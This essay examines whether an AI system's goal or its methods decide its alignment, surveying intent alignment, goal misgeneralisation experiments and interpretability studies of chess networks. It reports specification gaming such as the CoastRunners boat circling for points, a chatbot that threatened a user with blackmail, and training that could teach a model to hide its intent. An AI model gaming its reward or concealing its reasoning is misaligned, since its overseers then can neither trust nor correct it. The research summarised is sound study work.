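# Whether an AI System's Goals or Its Methods Decide If It Is Aligned

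## What does it mean to judge an AI by its goal and not by its methods?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to do what people want. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the worry, which is older than the term, back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960, Wiener urged his readers to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they truly wanted. His concern was the machine's purpose rather than its methods. Much later writing on alignment keeps this emphasis and judges whether a system is aligned by comparing its goal with the one its makers intended.

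To judge an AI system by its goal is to consider it aligned if it pursues the goal its designers intended, whatever its methods and level of skill. A system that pursued that goal badly would still be aligned, as would a highly capable one that pursued it through reasoning no human can follow.

The view has something obvious going for it, which is that people build capable systems largely in the hope of methods they could not have found themselves. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, surprised human experts with a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, cite this move, known as Move 37, as a case of welcome ingenuity: the program had a correct objective, so its creativity worked in its designers' favour. If strangeness alone counted against alignment,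 Move 37 would be a defect. (AlphaGo could only make legal moves, so nobody had to ask what it might have done to win outside the rules.)

### Agents, policies and rewards

An *agent*, in this literature, is a system that takes in information about its situation and acts on it, over and over. A program that steers a boat in a video game is one example, and a language model that runs commands on a computer is another. The agent's *policy*, usually written π, is the rule that fixes which action it takes in each situation. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to what the agent does or reaches. Most of the classic examples in this debate come from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the agent acts, the reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The aim is a policy that makes the expected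 total

E[R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …]

as large as possible, where s₁ is the first situation the agent meets, a₁ is the action that π picks there, and so on.

This sum has no separate term for methods. Two policies with the same expected total count as equally good, even if one behaves in a way that would horrify the designer. A designer who dislikes a method has to express that in R, for instance by subtracting points for certain actions.

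A *method* here is the way a system pursues a goal. Methods often rest on *heuristics*, learned rules of thumb that usually help. For example, an agent in a maze might learn to keep the wall on its right. *Capability* is how well a system can reach whatever goal it pursues, good or bad. A situation is *out of distribution* if nothing of its kind occurred in training. For the maze agent, that might be a maze whose exit is among walls disconnected from the one it follows, so the right-hand rule never leads it there.

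### Three things "the goal" can mean

The "goal" in this thesis could mean at least three things. The *intended goal* is what the designers or users want the system to bring about. The *given goal* is the reward, instruction or score they use to convey that aim to the system. The *learned goal* is what the trained system actually steers towards, including in situations unlike its training.

Researchers at DeepMind made nearly the same distinctions in 2018. As Analytics India Magazine reported, they separated the ideal specification (the designers' wishes), the design specification (the blueprint they use to build the system) and the revealed specification (the system's behaviour). But a learned goal differs slightly from a revealed specification, because different goals can produce the same behaviour.

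Translating the intended goal into the given one is already difficult. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this step specification, which means conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. This is fairly easy for some tasks. For example, a designer can describe precisely which tiles of an image test contain a traffic light. For many other tasks, people cannot express the nuances of what they want mathematically, so they settle for something measurable that seems close.

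The standard example is a reinforcement learning agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) explains that most people understand the goal of the game to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress along the course. The researchers trained the agent on the score because they assumed it would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

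The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It also scored, on average, 20 per cent more than human players, and more than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The boat's circling was an excellent method of scoring points, but it was not a method of racing, since the boat never finished. When the researchers chose the score as the reward, before training began, they gave the agent a different goal from the one they intended. The agent then did very well by the given goal and failed by the intended one. So the boat is no counterexample to the view that goals decide alignment. On that view, the fault lies in the goal, and Move 37 differs from the boat's circling because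 AlphaGo's designers did want it to win at Go.

Telling the two kinds of case apart requires knowing the intended goal beforehand, and that knowledge can be incomplete. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the red block over. A better specification would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face and the red block to sit squarely over the blue one. Both conditions are obvious once someone has seen the failure. Someone testing whether an algorithm can maximise a reward will also count the flipped block as a success, since the agent found a new way to do that, while someone who wants stacked blocks will not. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped block to Move 37, and they acknowledge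 that they have no objective way to distinguish between them.

What the boat agent learned is a separate question, and watching it circle does not settle it. The agent may have learned to seek points in general, to steer towards those three targets, or to do little more than turn at a certain rate in a certain lagoon. Testing it with the targets moved elsewhere would help, because the agent would then be out of distribution, in a situation unlike its training. A system does not necessarily learn the goal it was trained on. Humans are the usual example, since natural selection optimised them for reproductive fitness but few people try to maximise the number of their descendants. Even when the given goal is faultless, a system may learn a different one, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

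### Christiano's definition

The best-known attempt to define alignment by a system's goals is in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. He wrote that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H, the person it works for, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano called this *intent alignment*, and the name is still used.

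Christiano explained alignment by analogy with a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what a person, H, wants. The assistant may still misunderstand an instruction, know too little about the world to foresee an action's bad side effect, or know too little about H to see that H would mind it. They may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. None of these failures makes the assistant unaligned, because Christiano uses the word to describe the assistant's motives, not their knowledge or ability. If the assistant learned everything there is to know about H, they would make fewer mistakes and be a better assistant, but Christiano wrote that "it won't make them more aligned".

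The definition depends on how one reads the phrase "what H wants". Suppose the assistant believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H actually prefers oranges. On what philosophers call the *de re* reading (about the thing), the phrase refers to oranges, so the assistant is not trying to do what H wants. On the *de dicto* reading (about the description), the assistant is trying to do what H wants if it is trying to satisfy that description, even though it is mistaken about what fits. Christiano means the *de dicto* reading. He thought the other defensible too, but liked it less because it brings in many other problems that he considered less urgent.

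Trying to satisfy the description includes trying to find out what fits it. The aligned assistant has to decide whether to ask about the fruit, based on how much the choice matters to H, how confident the assistant already is, and how annoying the question would be. They can also get this decision wrong and still be aligned.

Conversely, suppose H does like apples, but the assistant buys them simply because that is what it does. H is satisfied, but the assistant is not aligned in Christiano's sense. If H came to prefer oranges and said so, this assistant would keep buying apples, whereas an aligned one would switch to oranges.

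Intent alignment therefore does not match the common view exactly. A system can be intent-aligned while pursuing the wrong goal, if it has made an honest mistake about what its operator wants. And a system that training has fixed on the intended goal may not be intent-aligned, if it would keep pursuing that goal after the operator wanted something else. For example, a boat agent that had learned only to finish races would satisfy the common view, but it would hardly count as *trying to do what its designers wanted*. Christiano allowed that the question may have no meaning for systems with very low capabilities, such as an assistant that cannot recognise or communicate with its operator. The CoastRunners agent seems to be such a system, although people often use it to illustrate misalignment.

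He also called his own definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear how words like "motive" apply to an AI system, and he thought it was a mistake to infer a system's motives from the objective that training optimised, giving reproductive fitness as an example. He considered "what H wants" even more troublesome than "trying", and counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

### Motivation and competence

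Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, restated the definition in a comment on the post as a way to divide the work into two subproblems. The first is to build an AI system that is trying to do what people want, and the second is to make it competent enough to succeed. Shah called this the motivation-competence decomposition and contrasted it with an older one, in which researchers first define the behaviour they want and then work out how to optimise for it.

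The boat race shows the risk in the older division: the system optimised a slightly wrong definition very well, and the result was useless. Shah connected this pattern with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises hard for it, so a small error in the definition can produce a very bad outcome. He expected the motivation-competence split to fail less badly, since a system that means well but lacks skill will probably cause only small problems. He also pointed out that people do manage the motivation half. We can easily imagine a person sincerely trying to help someone else, but hardly one who could derive the optimal behaviour for that person's goals. He acknowledged that the split is informal, that little research had used it, and that many of his colleagues would expect any sufficiently intelligent system to behave like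 a maximiser of some fixed objective anyway.

Critics doubt that motivation and competence can be separated so cleanly. A narrower objection in the same discussion was that the distinction implies that motivation is the more urgent problem. Christiano conceded that he should not have used a definition to suggest priorities, but he still wanted a word for the motivation problem alone.

### Definitions that look at results or behaviour

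Some researchers contrast intent alignment with *outcome alignment*, which counts a system as aligned if its actual effects are what people want. The assistant with the apples is intent-aligned but not outcome-aligned. An assistant who buys apples out of habit, for an H who happens to like them, is outcome-aligned but not intent-aligned. The argument for the outcome definition is that people ultimately care about results, and a system's good intentions do little to make up for bad ones.

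Defining alignment to mean that running the system produces good results is too broad, because almost anything that improves results then counts as alignment, including better weather predictions. Christiano objected to broad definitions for this reason. He thought that a definition that cannot distinguish alignment from capability is not useful and does not fit how people normally use the word.

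Großmann also objects that judging an AI system by its eventual consequences relies on hindsight. Suppose a system in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and Transformers later contributed to severe social harm. The system behaved well by what anyone knew or intended in 2000, but a test based on eventual consequences would relabel it as misaligned decades later, and it is unclear how long one would have to wait before the label was final. Großmann compares this with the law of negligence, which judges an action by what a person could have known at the time. Großmann seems right that bad outcomes do not prove misalignment, though they can still be evidence of it.

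A third group of definitions is based on behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a misaligned system as one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Its example is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and threaten them. The report counts this as misalignment because nobody intended such outputs, a judgement that doesn't require knowing the chatbot's goal. Company practice is similar. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior".

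Philosophers disagree too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes both Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, and Joe Carlsmith, who defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. Under Carlsmith's definition, an unintended method counts as misaligned only if it results from a faulty objective. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) finds the usual talk of "human intentions or values" ambiguous because it doesn't specify whose values come first, and instead bases the definition on the principal-agent framework from economics, which deals with one party acting on behalf of another.

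### What researchers mean by the word in 2026

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, that these are separate ideas. They point out that alignment is a relation, so a definition has to specify both what is being aligned and what it is being aligned to. They find three main answers in the research literature.

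They call the first Task Reliability. A system is aligned if it does what people want it to do, and misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent outputs possible. Researchers use "alignment" in this sense when they talk about aligning a language model by making it follow instructions better or invent fewer facts. On this definition, the apple-buying assistant is misaligned, and so is any system that could do its task better. Making a system more skilled therefore makes it more aligned, which contradicts Christiano.

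Under Social Judiciousness, the second test, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. A recommender system that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished, but leaves its users addicted or polarised, passes the test of Task Reliability and fails this one. The common view would also have to call this system aligned, because it pursues the goal its designers intended, so any complaint would be about that goal.

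The third, Takeover Avoidance, grew out of concern about future systems far more capable than people. Under this view, a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The target the system optimises for has to be aligned, and Jha and colleagues stress that this target may not be the one its designers intended or specified. The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared in this line of research, around 2016, before other fields took it up.

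Jha and colleagues also argue that work on one of these ideals can set back another. Reducing a model's tendency to state falsehoods helps with Social Judiciousness, because the model then spreads less misinformation. But someone worried about takeover may not welcome the change without specific countermeasures, because it makes a possibly misaligned system more competent. Training a model so that its visible reasoning never looks objectionable may please its developers but also teach the model to hide its intent. Jha and colleagues grant that some work, such as filtering training data, can serve several ideals at once. Their case is conceptual, and they leave it to later experiments to measure how much a given reduction in falsehoods would increase a model's ability to deceive. Still, a few real conflicts are enough to show that "alignment" has more than one meaning.

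Intent alignment supports the view that goals decide, provided "the goal" means doing what the operator wants, and not a particular thing the operator happens to want. Takeover Avoidance comes close because it also judges a system by its aim, but it requires only that the aim be harmless. The other definitions each reject some part of the view. Outcome alignment and Task Reliability also depend on skill, so an unskilled system with a perfect goal can fail both. Social Judiciousness applies a standard that the designers' own goal may not meet. Definitions based on behaviour count methods directly, because a method is behaviour. If a method conflicts with what people intended, the system is to that extent misaligned, however good its goal.

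## Can two agents that use different heuristics have the same goal?

Judging a system by its goal rather than its methods only makes sense if agents with different methods can share a goal. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol suggests that they can. Both players were trying to win, but the move surprised experts who shared that aim. The rules of Go define winning for both players, though, so nobody has to work out their goals. A trained agent's goal usually does have to be worked out, and a toy example shows what that involves.

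### Three agents and a coin

In a hypothetical example, an agent starts in the bottom left square of a grid with five columns and five rows. This square is (1,1), where the first number is the column and the second is the row. The agent moves one square left, right, up or down at each step. Its designers want it to collect a coin, which is always in the top right corner, (5,5), during training. Training could produce any of three agents.

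| Agent | Rule | Coin at (5,5), as in training | Coin at (2,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right to the wall, then up to the wall | Along the bottom, up the right side: 8 steps | Same path as before; misses the coin |
| B | Towards the coin, horizontally first | Along the bottom, up the right side: 8 steps | One step right, three up: 4 steps |
| C | Towards the coin, vertically first | Up the left side, along the top: 8 steps | Three steps up, one right: 4 steps |

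In training, all three collect the coin in the fewest possible steps. A shortest route to the corner takes four steps right and four up, which can be ordered in 70 ways. A reward for reaching the coin quickly is the same for all 70 routes. Someone watching the training episodes would group A with B, not C, because A and B visit exactly the same squares.

Moving the coin to (2,4) changes the grouping. B and C each reach it in four steps, by routes that share no square except the first and last. A walks to the empty corner. So different methods can serve one goal, and identical behaviour can hide two. The corner was a *proxy* for the coin, meaning something that went along with the intended goal in training but can come apart from it. (Researchers have trained real agents with this sort of fault.)

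One possible test is whether the two agents steer to the same result when circumstances change, even if they take different paths. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) supports the emphasis on change, arguing that a goal-directed policy would need to adapt to new circumstances and would probably have to select actions for their consequences.

One difficulty with the test is choosing which circumstances to change. On its way to the corner, A crosses every square of the bottom row and the right-hand column, so it would still pick up the coin in 8 of the 24 squares where the coin could be. A tester who tried only those squares would conclude that A was after the coin.

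The other problem is that steering towards a result is different from reaching it. If the coin is at (2,4) again and the square (2,2) is blocked, C goes up the left side and collects the coin as before. B steps right to (2,1), tries to go up, and stays there, pushing against the block. B and C still share a goal, because B is still trying to get to the coin and only lacks the capability to get round obstacles. Sharing a goal therefore doesn't require succeeding in the same places. This is easy to see in a grid whose rules we wrote ourselves, but it may not be with a real system, and there is a theorem on how little we can settle here from behaviour alone.

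### What AlphaZero's openings show

Chess has real agents that differ in the way B and C do. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) followed its neural network through a million steps of chess training. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, was a co-author.

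At first the network gave all moves roughly equal weight. It largely learned what the pieces are worth between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and recognisable openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000. Some of its preferences were temporary. For example, after both sides had advanced the king's pawn, the network began to favour pushing the queen's pawn as White's second move, then almost as quickly switched to a knight move.

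Kramnik looked through sample games between successive versions before he saw the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges. The version at 64,000 steps seemed to beat the one at 32,000 mainly because it handled king safety better, so the earlier version underestimated the later one's attacks and long-term sacrifices. By 128,000 steps, the program often predicted correctly which attacks would fail. It sometimes accepted a sacrificed piece, defended, and won with the extra material.

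AlphaZero trained on the results of its games from beginning to end, so its given goal stayed the same, but its rules of thumb about how to win changed almost beyond recognition.

Separate training runs also ended up with different rules of thumb. McGrath and colleagues compared how four runs with different random starting points answered the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's third move brings out a bishop to attack a black knight. Black's two main replies are to push a pawn to a6, which challenges the bishop, or to bring out the second knight, which is called the Berlin defence. After a million steps, two of the runs gave the pawn move 89.2 and 85.8 per cent of the probability. The other two gave it 2.0 and 4.6 per cent, and gave the Berlin 92.8 and 88.9 per cent.

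McGrath and colleagues did not find this very surprising, since there is no major difference in merit between the replies in chess theory. ChessBase's *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an account of the study for chess players, concluded that there is no "unique" good chess player. Human players had long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at top level. When McGrath and colleagues repeated their analysis of chess concepts on a second run, however, the concepts developed much as they had in the first.

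The four runs very probably steer to the same result across ordinary chess. Every opponent leads the program into positions it has not met before, yet AlphaZero, with its search, plays at a superhuman level. A program that played a fixed sequence of moves, as A does, would lose to any competent player. This is better evidence that the runs share the goal of winning than the fact that they had the same reward, since A, B and C also had the same reward. We can't tell from the runs' openings whether they would still agree under less familiar rules, such as a variant of chess where the aim is to lose all one's pieces.

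### One agent, several rules of thumb

It is harder to say whether the early versions of AlphaZero, such as the one at 16,000 steps that kept losing material, already had the goal of winning. *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2023) studies a simpler learner that makes the issue easier to see.

Researchers trained 100 copies of one agent on an artificial search problem. At each step, every copy saw the solutions and scores of three randomly chosen neighbours and produced a new solution. Each copy's reward was its own score. The agent began by answering at random. By around 1,500 rounds of training it had learned to copy the most common solution among its neighbours, and by around 2,500 it copied the best one. Some time after 3,000, it began to copy the best neighbour only if that neighbour's score was higher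 than its own, and otherwise searched at random. The final version averaged a score of 83.03, against 77.54 for the best of twelve standard strategies.

Copying the majority and copying the best solution often produce the same behaviour. To tell them apart, Ha and Jeong took the agent out of its group and showed it three invented neighbours, two of whom shared a solution that scored worse than the third's. This test served the same purpose as moving the coin, and it showed that the agent at the earlier stage copied the majority.

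The early and later agents had different goals under the test of sameness, because the early one steered towards what was popular and the later one towards what scored well. One could instead say that the agent had the goal of a high score all along and found better ways to get it, since following the crowd is a sensible rule for an agent that seeks a good score and knows little. But the first answer is more useful if the worry is about what a system will do next, because an agent that copies the majority will go on copying a bad majority, whatever reward produced the habit.

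### The argument about evolution and AlphaGo

The best-known argument about goals and changed circumstances is the comparison with human evolution. Natural selection optimised people for reproductive fitness, but they later used contraception.

Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) disputes the premise. Evolution selects for particular traits, Sotala argued, and the traits keep changing. Soot from factories favoured dark peppered moths over light ones, and cleaner air later favoured the light ones again. In humans, evolution selected for a wish to have children, a wish to look after them, an interest in sex, and many other desires. People still act on all of these. Sotala therefore read the human case as weak evidence that goals survive a growth in ability, and gave the post the alternative title *Evolution suggests robust rather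 than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. (*Evolution Solved Alignment* is blunter still: *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* counts humanity as a great success by evolution's own measure.)

A commenter called leogao agreed that people still have the drives they evolved with, but thought the problem was that the same drives now have different consequences. Sotala accepted this and objected only to the stronger claim that behaviour would depart from the original goal until it became practically unrecognisable.

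A drive can stay the same while behaviour changes, leogao argued, because drives differ in how tightly they specify behaviour. At one extreme are drives like blinking and breathing. It is hard to say whether a person has a goal of breathing or just a clock that makes them breathe, because here the goal *is* the behaviour. At the other extreme are abstract drives, such as the desire for knowledge or the fear of death, which leave behaviour almost entirely open. A desire for knowledge once led people to try every plant to see which were edible, and it now leads them to launch rockets. People eradicated smallpox by methods with no precedent in their evolution, but they were motivated by the old drives of curiosity, altruism and fear of death.

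In the grid, A belongs near the breathing end. B and C are further along, though not very far, because each has only one way to reach a coin.

Sotala did not dispute the range but drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. If you told ancient people a story about sorcerers who used powerful magic to rid the world of a disease, they would not follow the technical details, but they would understand why anyone would want to do it. So if an AI's drives generalised to new situations in the same way, we would probably still be happy with the result. This test is looser than the one with the coin, since it requires only that we recognise the motive. It would let through some changes that matter, because we can recognise a conqueror's motives and still not want to live under his rule.

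Sotala contrasted AlphaGo with evolution, arguing that training always rewarded AlphaGo for winning, even as the tactics that won changed, and so shaped it consistently towards a single goal. leogao doubted that AlphaGo had much of an abstract drive to win, and thought it was more likely to be a pile of separate drives, each covering some kind of situation that comes up in Go. leogao expected few people to agree, and added that the matter would be hard to settle without better ways of seeing inside the network. Sotala agreed with the guess, but pointed out that training would still have shaped all those drives towards whatever brings the program closer to a won position.

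The two largely agreed about what was inside AlphaGo but differed over how much that mattered. Sotala's reply is convincing for situations like those in training. Suppose we replaced B with a table of 24 ready-made routes, one for each square where the coin could lie. Nobody could tell the table from B by watching it on the grid, and it would be odd to deny that the table steers towards the coin. If we then add a sixth row and a sixth column, B still works, but the table has no entries for the 11 new squares. Training shaped every entry towards the coin, but we can't infer from that what happens when the coin lies on a square with no entry.

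The answer also depends on whether "AlphaGo" means its networks or the whole program, which also used an explicit search through possible future moves. Even if the networks were a collection of narrow drives, the search compared moves by the positions they led to.

### Does a bundle of heuristics have a goal at all?

One answer is yes, to the extent that the goal predicts what the bundle does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns this idea into a number. The method takes a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each outcome, and builds a model of how agents at every level of competence would behave if they were optimising it. It then finds how well the best-fitting of these models predicts the agent's actual choices, compared with blind guessing. For a single choice between n actions, the score comes to the average of

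log₂ p(a) − log₂ (1/n),

where p(a) is the probability that the best-fitting model gave to the action the agent took.

Suppose the coin is equally likely to be one step to the left or one step to the right, and the utility function values getting the coin. An agent that always takes the coin scores 1 bit, the maximum with two actions. An agent that aims for the coin but misses it one time in ten scores about 0.53. An agent that always steps right, as A would, gets the coin half the time and scores 0, because assuming that it wants the coin predicts its moves no better than guessing. An agent that always steps away from the coin also scores 1 bit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* accepts this odd result because such consistent failure is no accident, but allows that some people may prefer a negative score.

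The score depends only on behaviour, so an agent with only a collection of drives can score as highly as a careful planner. If this answer is correct, Sotala is right about AlphaGo, and the table of 24 routes has the same goal as B as long as the grid has 25 squares. An agent can also make mistakes and still have the goal, which fits the idea that goals and capabilities are separate.

The other answer is that a goal has to do more than predict behaviour. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), goals are mental states that combine with each other. For example, the goal of running the Boston marathon and the goal of avoiding injury combine into the goal of running it without getting injured. Goals also combine with new knowledge about the world, which the paper calls perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

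A fixed heuristic may fail on both counts. B can do nothing with the news that (2,2) is blocked. Nor does joining two good rules together always give a good rule for the joint goal. Suppose there are coins at (5,5) and (1,3), and B's designers combine its rules for each by running one after the other, the corner first. B takes 8 steps to the corner and then 6 to the second coin, 14 in all. An agent that treated "both coins" as one goal would go up the left side, collect the coin at (1,3) on the way, and finish in 8. In the paper's notation, where π*_A is the best policy for goal A and ⊕ means combination,

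π*_A ⊕ π*_B ≠ π*_{A⊕B}.

By this standard a pile of drives might win a great many games of Go without having the goal of winning.

Some researchers would stop looking for a goal inside the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment that trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. The researchers then trained a second classifier to tell from the raw weights alone which task each network had learned, but it failed. They concluded that networks do not encode goals directly, because so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The networks only sorted points into two groups, so it is a stretch to say that they had goals. If the conclusion is right, though, it counts against looking for one shared mechanism. It does not count against the test with the moved coin, because that test never required B and C to be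 alike inside.

Leela Chess Zero, a close relative of AlphaGo, is a chess program trained the same way as AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether its network, used without search, was purely a collection of heuristics. They took about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. They slightly changed each position, then copied the network's internal activity from the changed position into its processing of the original, one square at a time.

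If the network looked ahead, the square where a piece would land two turns later ought to matter more than most, and it did. Disturbing that square at one layer cut the odds of the correct move enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Disturbing most other squares had a much smaller effect. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that look-ahead can extend to seven moves and include alternative lines of play, but varies a good deal with the position.

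So Leela's network has more than narrow drives, but it does have them, and they sometimes determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer and the final output did not. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and nearly half ended in checkmate. In about two thirds of the puzzles, the network's final choice was a quiet move instead.

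The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that learned habits of safe play were overriding it. To test this, they adjusted the network's internal activity so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. The reward did not cause the failures either, since the training procedure's own search put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move in these positions. The positions had probably never come up in training, where playing safe is usually a good idea.

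In these positions the network behaves a little like A, following a habit that used to lead to the goal. Someone who thinks a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour can still say that the network is trying to win, since winning predicts most of its moves, and can explain the missed checkmates as a lack of skill. The missed checkmates are harder to explain on the stricter view. The network had the relevant knowledge, and even its own estimate of who was winning favoured the correct move in 97 per cent of the puzzles, but that knowledge did not decide what it played. With enough search added, the complete program finds the missed moves, so whether Leela steers towards a win in these positions depends partly on whether the search counts as part of the agent.

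## When do agents trained in the same environment learn different goals?

Leela missed its checkmates in positions that were probably unfamiliar. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) created unfamiliar situations on purpose. They trained agents on video games in which a proxy coincided with the intended goal, then changed the games so that it no longer did. Their experiments were the first to show *goal misgeneralisation* in deep reinforcement learning, in which an agent's behaviour looks right in training but the agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations outside the training distribution.

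### The coin, the cheese and the keys

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only source of points in the game. The software keeps generating new levels, so memorising a few sequences of moves doesn't help. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It behaved like agent A in the grid, though it was much more skilled.

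The CoinRun agent's reward was well chosen, because only the coin ever earned points, but the agent scores badly in the new levels. The CoastRunners boat had the opposite problem, scoring very well on a badly chosen reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both faults as routes to misalignment.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze where, during training, a mouse had to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was then placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner, using a larger region for each new agent. Somewhat to their surprise, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner had become an unreliable guide to the cheese.

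In a third game, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

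In the last experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, so that it had to choose between colour and shape. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102, leaving out mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). This wasn't obviously a mistake, since seeking yellow things and seeking lines had earned the same reward in training. It was goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but the agent did well if they wanted it to seek yellow things.

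When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the coin agent became far more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more random placement helped further. Before this change, the levels had varied only in their layout. The agent learned to navigate from that variety, but it needed variety in the coin's position to learn where to go.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce skills that still work in new environments, and a proxy for the intended goal. Both conditions are common, so the researchers expect the outcome to depend mostly on the *inductive biases* of the network and the training algorithm, their built-in tendencies to learn some things more readily than others. A proxy has an advantage if it is simpler to detect than the real goal, as the direction "right" may be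 simpler to detect than a coin, or if it comes up more often, as keys do on the way to chests.

### Beyond a few arcade games

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same failure in a wider range of systems. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it had an expert partner to follow. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner through an obstacle course and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its own reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This was a failure of capability, and it did less harm, because an agent that does nothing scores about zero, while one that skilfully follows a bad guide scores well below zero.

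A model can learn an unintended goal without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples in which the model asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

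In another of their experiments, agents trained in the same environment with the same rules and reward, but with episodes of different lengths. The environment was a grid with apples, monsters and shields. An apple was worth a point, a collision with a monster cost a point, and a shield was worth nothing in itself but destroyed a monster on contact. Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 200. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents in the short episodes did well by going for shields. Over 200 steps, the agents often destroyed every monster, after which shields were useless. In long test episodes, the agents trained on short ones kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

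An agent can also create the unfamiliar situation itself. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting better always increased its reward. Once it became good, it cut down nearly all the trees and then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing.

### The same training with a different random seed

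Langosco and colleagues reported consistent behaviour across several random seeds in each of their experiments. A seed is a number that fixes the random elements of a training run, such as the network's initial weights and the levels the agent encounters. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied the yellow gem case more closely by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze.

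They simplified it partly because of a flaw in the original. The game shrank each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent saw it, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The agent couldn't choose a line it couldn't see, so the 89 per cent figure is weaker evidence that it preferred colour than it seems. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system is capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation, and the agent may not have been capable of that in many of those mazes.

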